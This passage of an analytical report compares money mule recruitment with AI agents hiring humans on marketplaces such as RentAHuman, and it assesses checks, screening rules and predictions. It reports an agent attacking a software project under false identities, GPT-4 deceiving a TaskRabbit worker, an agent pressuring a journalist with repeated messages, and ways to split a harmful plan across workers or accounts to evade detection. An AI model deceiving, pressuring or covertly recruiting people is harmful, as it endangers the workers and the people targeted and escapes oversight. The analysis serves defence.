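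A complete case has also had little time to occur. In 2023 an agent needed a researcher to operate its browser. Luna and Mona hired staff only in 2026, the year RentAHuman opened. Fraud gangs, by comparison, were already advertising for mules on large career sites in 2006.

Access to money may help explain why the elements have not yet appeared together in one case. GPT-4 paid its worker from a debit card that the testers had loaded, Luna had a company card and a bank account that Andon Labs opened for it, and Mona received starting capital along with its lease. In each case, people who wanted the agent to hire somebody gave it the money to do so. The agent that attacked the software project had internet access and several false identities, but AISI reports no attempt to pay anyone, and the people it approached had nothing to gain by helping.

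## What the mule record predicts for AI hiring, and which checks could carry over

Nobody has yet documented an AI system hiring an unwitting helper for a harmful aim of its own, so any forecast has to rely on similar cases. Money mule recruitment provides the most cases, and police, banks and job sites already have checks against it. Some of these checks could also work against a harmful AI employer, depending on which stage of hiring they apply to.

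| Stage | Check against mule recruitment | Nearest equivalent for an AI employer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Job sites verify employers and remove fake jobs | Marketplaces register agents | Reliable proof of who is behind an agent |
| Interview | Jobseekers look up the company and the interviewer | Workers can message the requester | A way to check the answers |
| Task | Banks monitor payments through an account | Marketplaces can screen their own listings | A view of all the tasks one requester orders |
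| Payment | Banks block or reverse transfers | Marketplaces hold the pay until the work is done | A check before the work is done |
| Aftermath | Banks close accounts, and police warn or arrest mules | Marketplaces suspend accounts | A record that follows the requester elsewhere |

### Who may advertise

Job sites try to stop fake employers before they reach job seekers. Indeed checks employers' identities, and LinkedIn lets employers post jobs with verified company information. In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 makes job sites responsible for removing fraudulent advertisements. A scheme called JobsAware began auditing and certifying job boards in 2024, but Jeffreson and colleagues report that only a few recruitment websites have joined.

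Which?'s *Job scams* shows how a fake employer can get past such checks. Which? investigators applied on Indeed for a customer service job, apparently at a real firm called SJL Insurance. A week later, someone using the name of a real SJL employee emailed them to say that the job actually involved transferring clients' payments, and asked for identity documents to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange. The real employee confirmed that no such job existed, and Which? thinks the scammer was probably hiring money mules. The advertisement had described an ordinary job at a believable salary, and the suspicious request came only later, by email, so a moderator who read the advertisement would have found little to object to.

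The companies' figures do not show how well their checks work. LinkedIn told Which? that it removes 99 per cent of spam and scam advertisements before any member reports them, but nobody can count the ones that LinkedIn and its members both miss. The job site Indeed removes tens of millions of listings a month, but that doesn't show how many fake jobs remain. Losses from employment scams rose from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), though they might have risen further without the checks. A better test would compare the number of fake jobs on a site before and after it began verifying employers.

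Marketplaces for AI agents have looser and less settled rules. Under one version of RentAHuman's instructions, reproduced in Open Skill Index's *Skills rentahuman*, an agent must be linked to a human operator's account to post a job. The operator can enter a code that the agent supplies, or pay $9.99 a month for verification. Under the version in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, an agent can register itself with only a name and an email address. Neither version is dated, so it's unclear whether the marketplace tightened or relaxed its rule.

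A second marketplace has waived a check of this kind. According to *Human Pages*, new agents must post a code on social media or make a payment before they can offer work, and those that choose the free route can make only one job offer every two days. But according to a Glama listing for the same marketplace, it activates agents automatically during its launch and allows each one 15 jobs a day. A new marketplace needs customers, so it has a reason to drop checks that slow them down.

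Even a strict identity check would establish only who the employer is. Andon Labs, which hired shop staff through its agent Luna, is a real company and could pass one easily. If an agent working for a verified company began pursuing an aim nobody there intended, its job advertisements would still carry the company's name. The check would give investigators someone to contact afterwards, but it would not warn the applicants.

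### What an applicant can find out

Advice to jobseekers is meant to expose human employers who have something to hide. Which? recommends never accepting a job without a formal interview, and holding remote interviews by video so that the applicant can see the interviewer. AARP repeats LinkedIn's suggestion to check when a recruiter created their profile and whether they have a verified email address. These tests would also count against honest AI employers. Luna kept its camera off because it had no face, and an honest agent's account may be as new as a fraudster's.

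In an Indeed survey in India, 51 per cent of employees and jobseekers were not confident that they could tell a real recruiter from a scammer (Sharma, 2026, *More than 9 in 10 job seekers encounter fake job offers*).

Applicants can follow a simple rule without assessing the employer. craigslist's *Avoiding Scams* tells users that a request for a "code" or "verification" is always a scam. A worker who knew that could have rejected the RentAHuman listing for help with one-time passcodes. Report Fraud's rule about personal bank accounts works the same way. But no such rule covers photographing a building or phoning a library, because people have many honest reasons to pay for either.

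RentAHuman's home page invites requesters to check a worker's profile verification and then choose someone, or "let your AI agent make the match". It describes no equivalent check on requesters. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing workers whether a listing came from the website or from software, and adding warnings to risky kinds of task.

The warnings would probably help workers more than the labels, since knowing that an employer is an AI doesn't reveal what a job is for. Reliable labels would still help researchers compare complaints about agents with complaints about people. Some freelance sites already have rules about openness, but they apply to workers. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* (2025) describes terms that forbid workers to misrepresent AI-generated content as their own work. A rule for AI hiring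 would have to put a similar duty on clients.

A marketplace can detect pressure on a worker more easily than a hidden purpose. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* recounts how the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers looked for work on RentAHuman. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When Rogers hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and an email. Mule recruiters also use constant contact to keep people from thinking things over. According to Pkg Stats, RentAHuman already limits its notification emails to one every four hours per person. It could also limit how often a requester writes to someone who has not accepted a job, with little inconvenience to honest customers.

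### Why nobody sees all of a requester's tasks

Linda's bank had a record of every payment into and out of her account, though it did not know that she thought she was a translator. Those payments were the laundering, so the bank had evidence of the crime itself. A marketplace has a record only of the jobs a requester posted there, and the crime may become visible only when someone combines them with jobs posted elsewhere.

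JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, gives the example of a user who wants to stalk somebody and tells an agent to find out everything it can about that person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when the person leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address they visit in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is outside a third address at night. Each worker reports one ordinary fact, and only the agent and its user learn where the person lives, works and sleeps.

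If all three jobs came from one account, the marketplace might notice that they concerned the same person. An agent can avoid this by using several marketplaces, or several accounts on one. The documentation in Pkg Stats includes commands for creating and switching between identities, described as a convenience for agents with different kinds of work. A marketplace could still try to link the identities through a shared email address or payment card.

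A payment company could see payments to several marketplaces, but it would not normally see what the jobs were. A company that hosts the agent on its own servers can record every job the agent posts, whichever marketplace it uses. This makes the host the closest equivalent to a mule's bank.

Some hosts already let customers restrict what an agent can do. Sazabi, whose agent can connect to RentAHuman, lets customers make the connection read-only or switch off individual tools, including those that post jobs and release payments. Mehta and Deshkumar also want to require agents to get a person's approval before hiring anyone for high-risk work. Such controls could protect a well-meaning user from an agent that does more than the user intended. They would not stop a user who wants the agent to help commit a crime, and when someone runs an AI system on their own computer, there is no outside host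 to keep a record.

Marketplaces could also share information with each other. When banks in Project Hertha used risk scores from the wider payment system, detection improved most for schemes spread over many accounts, which resemble a plan spread over many workers. But UK banks have struggled to agree on sharing data even though fraud costs them money, and marketplaces may have less reason to share because they could lose nothing when an errand harms a stranger.

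Even a complete list of tasks might not reveal a plan. The stalker's errands stand out because they all concern one person, but renting storage space, buying tickets to a sporting event and asking where it takes place could be preparation for an attack, as in Krook's example, or for a company outing. Banks can train their detection systems on confirmed cases of laundering, while marketplaces have no confirmed cases of an AI system's harmful plan.

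A marketplace can ban whole types of task so that it doesn't have to judge each requester's purpose. MTurk's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, forbids unsolicited contact with third parties and marketing tasks that make workers register on another website. On RentAHuman, these rules would probably have excluded the phone calls to a library and the sign-ups through referral links. They would also exclude honest customers who want a phone call made. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* instead bans tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others. This rule excludes fewer honest customers, but it is harder to apply when a worker and a moderator can see only one errand.

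### The screening rules tested on RentAHuman

Mehta and Deshkumar tested whether simple software could find the abusive jobs among the 303 RentAHuman listings they had downloaded. They wrote seven rules, some to flag particular words and others to flag suspicious combinations of numbers.

| What the rule looks for | Listings flagged | Flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 1 |
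| Contact or payment outside the marketplace | 18 | 0 |
| Creating accounts | 8 | 0 |
| Following people on social media | 5 | 0 |
| Shared passwords | 4 | 0 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 0 |
| One-time passcodes | 1 | 0 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 1 |

The last row is smaller than the sum of the others because some listings broke more than one rule. The rules flagged 52 listings, including all 51 that the researchers had judged abusive. The remaining flagged listing was one of the 252 that they had judged honest, so the rules wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of that group.

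This result is optimistic because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so they already knew which ones the rules had to catch. They could notice, for instance, that many abusive jobs sent workers to WhatsApp or Telegram, and write a rule for that. They argue that labelling first prevented circularity, and it did keep the rules from influencing most of the labels. But a fair test would apply the finished rules to listings that nobody had looked at when writing them, and they did not do this.

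The rules also influenced two of the labels. One researcher had considered two listings borderline, and both researchers agreed to call them abusive only after the rules had flagged them. If they had decided the other way, the rules would have been wrong three times instead of once. The total of 51 is also uncertain, because the six classes of abuse add up to only 35. If 35 were the true number and the rules caught all of them, 17 of the 52 flags would be wrong.

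Much of the success depends on the rule about many places at a low price. The other six rules together produced 38 flags, so at least 13 of the 51 abusive listings broke only that rule. A requester could avoid it by posting several small listings instead of one large one. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this, and add that a careful requester could also reword a request or keep the conversation inside the marketplace. They offer the rules as a minimum defence.

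### What happens when abuse is rare

About one in six listings in this test was abusive, which made it easy for most flags to be right. In a larger and better-run marketplace, the share would probably be far lower. Suppose such a marketplace has 100,000 listings, 100 of them abusive, and its software catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Abusive | Honest | Total |
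|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 400 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,500 | 99,510 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 490 flags, or about 18 per cent, are right. The software wrongly flags just 0.4 per cent of honest listings, but there are so many honest listings that these mistakes outnumber all the abusive ones. The 0.4 per cent figure comes from a single mistake in 252 listings, which is too little data to measure the error rate precisely, so the true rate could be higher. If it were 2 per cent, which is compatible with that result, the software would flag about 2,000 honest listings and only about 4 per cent of its flags would be right.

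Such software would still be useful for choosing which listings a person should read. Nearly one in five flagged listings would be abusive, compared with one in a thousand listings picked at random. Reading all 490 flagged listings at five minutes each would take about 41 hours. Removing them all automatically would be a mistake, since that would turn away 400 honest customers to stop 90 abusive jobs.

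The assumed 90 per cent detection rate is generous for the jobs most relevant to unwitting help. The rules detect abuse that is visible in the advertisement, such as a request for a hundred email accounts. The stalker's request to report when somebody leaves a building breaks none of the seven rules if the stalker advertises for one worker at a normal price and keeps the conversation on the marketplace.

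### Holding the payment

A bank can stop the crime by blocking a transfer through a mule's account, because the criminals need the money to move. Blocking an errand runner's pay usually comes too late to prevent the first harm, because the requester may already have the photograph or information. A check at the payment stage can still punish the requester or discourage workers from helping again.

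Task marketplaces instead hold payments to settle disputes between requesters and workers. On RentAHuman, the requester reviews proof of the work and then releases the money. According to Open Skill Index, when a requester hires a particular person, the money goes to the worker automatically two days after the deadline unless the requester disputes the work. This protects workers from a requester who disappears, but it doesn't protect somebody who does the task as part of an application, as one of the researchers did by following an Instagram page. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to stop requesters from closing a job after people have applied unless they pay or formally reject the applicants.

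Companies that handle payments can at least help identify a requester. JURIST reports that RentAHuman settles payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers. Most of the 303 February listings also gave their price in ordinary money, and only 13 gave it in cryptocurrency. A card company may be able to establish who paid, but it could not learn from the payment whether the worker had watered a tree or watched somebody's house.

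RentAHuman can also refuse people before they do any work. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary tried to sign up from Iran and learned during registration that paid tasks were not available there. Checking a task's purpose would be much harder to automate than checking a worker's country, which is one item on a form, because a requester can lie about the purpose.

### What happens afterwards

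The consequences of muling fall on people whom banks and police can easily find. Of the 99 mules in the Home Office survey, 13 per cent had a bank account closed, 8 per cent spoke to the police without being arrested or charged, and 3 per cent were arrested or charged. Other banks can then see a marker against the mule on a fraud database.

An AI agent may lose much less. A marketplace can suspend its account, but an agent that can register with a new name and email address can return within minutes. To make the suspension last, the marketplace would need to apply it to the person or company behind the agent and to the payment card, and tell other marketplaces. This would bring the same problems as a fraud marker. A company whose agent misbehaved without its knowledge would need a way to appeal, as a deceived mule does.

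A milder measure could be modeled on the cease-and-desist notices police give to mules. Nobody has properly evaluated these notices, but officers told Jeffreson and colleagues that they work well for mules who have made only one or a few transfers. A marketplace that removes a harmful requester could write to everyone who worked for that requester, explain what it found and ask for the messages they exchanged. Workers who had noticed nothing would learn what they had helped with, and investigators might discover errands from other marketplaces.

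### Six predictions

The mule record supports several predictions about AI hiring. Researchers could test some now with harmless errands, but testing the others requires confirmed cases from police or marketplaces.

1. *A missing explanation will put off workers in financial trouble less than other workers.* In the Home Office survey, severe financial stress was more common among mules than among people who were willing to act as mules but had not. Researchers could offer workers the same errand with and without a stated reason. They would need both versions because people who are short of money may accept any job more readily. The prediction favours the view that an ordinary job offer is enough to get help. It fails if leaving out the reason deters both groups equally.

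2. *Most workers who become suspicious will ask a question, then carry on if the answer is plausible.* Adam, the mule who asked where the money came from, did this, and so did the TaskRabbit worker who asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. An experiment could add an odd detail to a harmless job and have an agent answer the workers' questions. This too would favour the view that a job offer is enough. If most of those who asked refused to continue despite a plausible answer, the prediction would be wrong.

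3. *Workers who discuss an odd errand with somebody outside the job will refuse it more often.* Josh, for example, quit after talking to his parents. A marketplace could ask a random half of its applicants to describe the job to a friend before accepting it. More refusals in that half would favour the view that recruits are a scheme's weakest part, and a cheap prompt might then make them weaker still. Equal refusals in both halves would refute the prediction.

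4. *Investigators will reach helpers before they reach organisers.* In the European police operation EMMA, police have consistently identified many more mules than recruiters. If the same happens with AI hiring and the schemes carry on with new workers, this would favour the view that a job offer is enough. The prediction fails if, in most of the first 20 or so published cases, investigators identify whoever ran the agent before they find any of its workers. This could well happen, because an AI company's records may lead straight to a user's account. Fraud gangs keep no such records with a company that might hand them over, so that result would favour the view that mules are a poor guide.

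5. *When one marketplace introduces strict checks, abusive requesters will move to others.* In the UK, some scams appear to have moved to payments abroad, which the new refund rule does not cover. Researchers could download the listings of several marketplaces every month and compare them before and after one of them changed its rules. A move elsewhere would favour the view that a job offer is enough, since requesters would have lost little except time. A fall in abuse at the stricter marketplace with no rise at the others would refute the prediction.

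6. *Helpers will work for the same harmful requester more often than mules make repeated transfers.* Frozen accounts end many mules' involvement, and people who run errands do not face that obstacle. Recruits who reshipped stolen goods forwarded several parcels each on average. In the Home Office survey, 36 per cent of muling activities happened only once. If a marketplace examined the requesters it had banned and found that more than 36 per cent of their workers had stopped after one errand, although the requester had offered them more, the prediction would be wrong. If far fewer had stopped, this would favour the view that mules are a poor guide, at least to how long a helper lasts.
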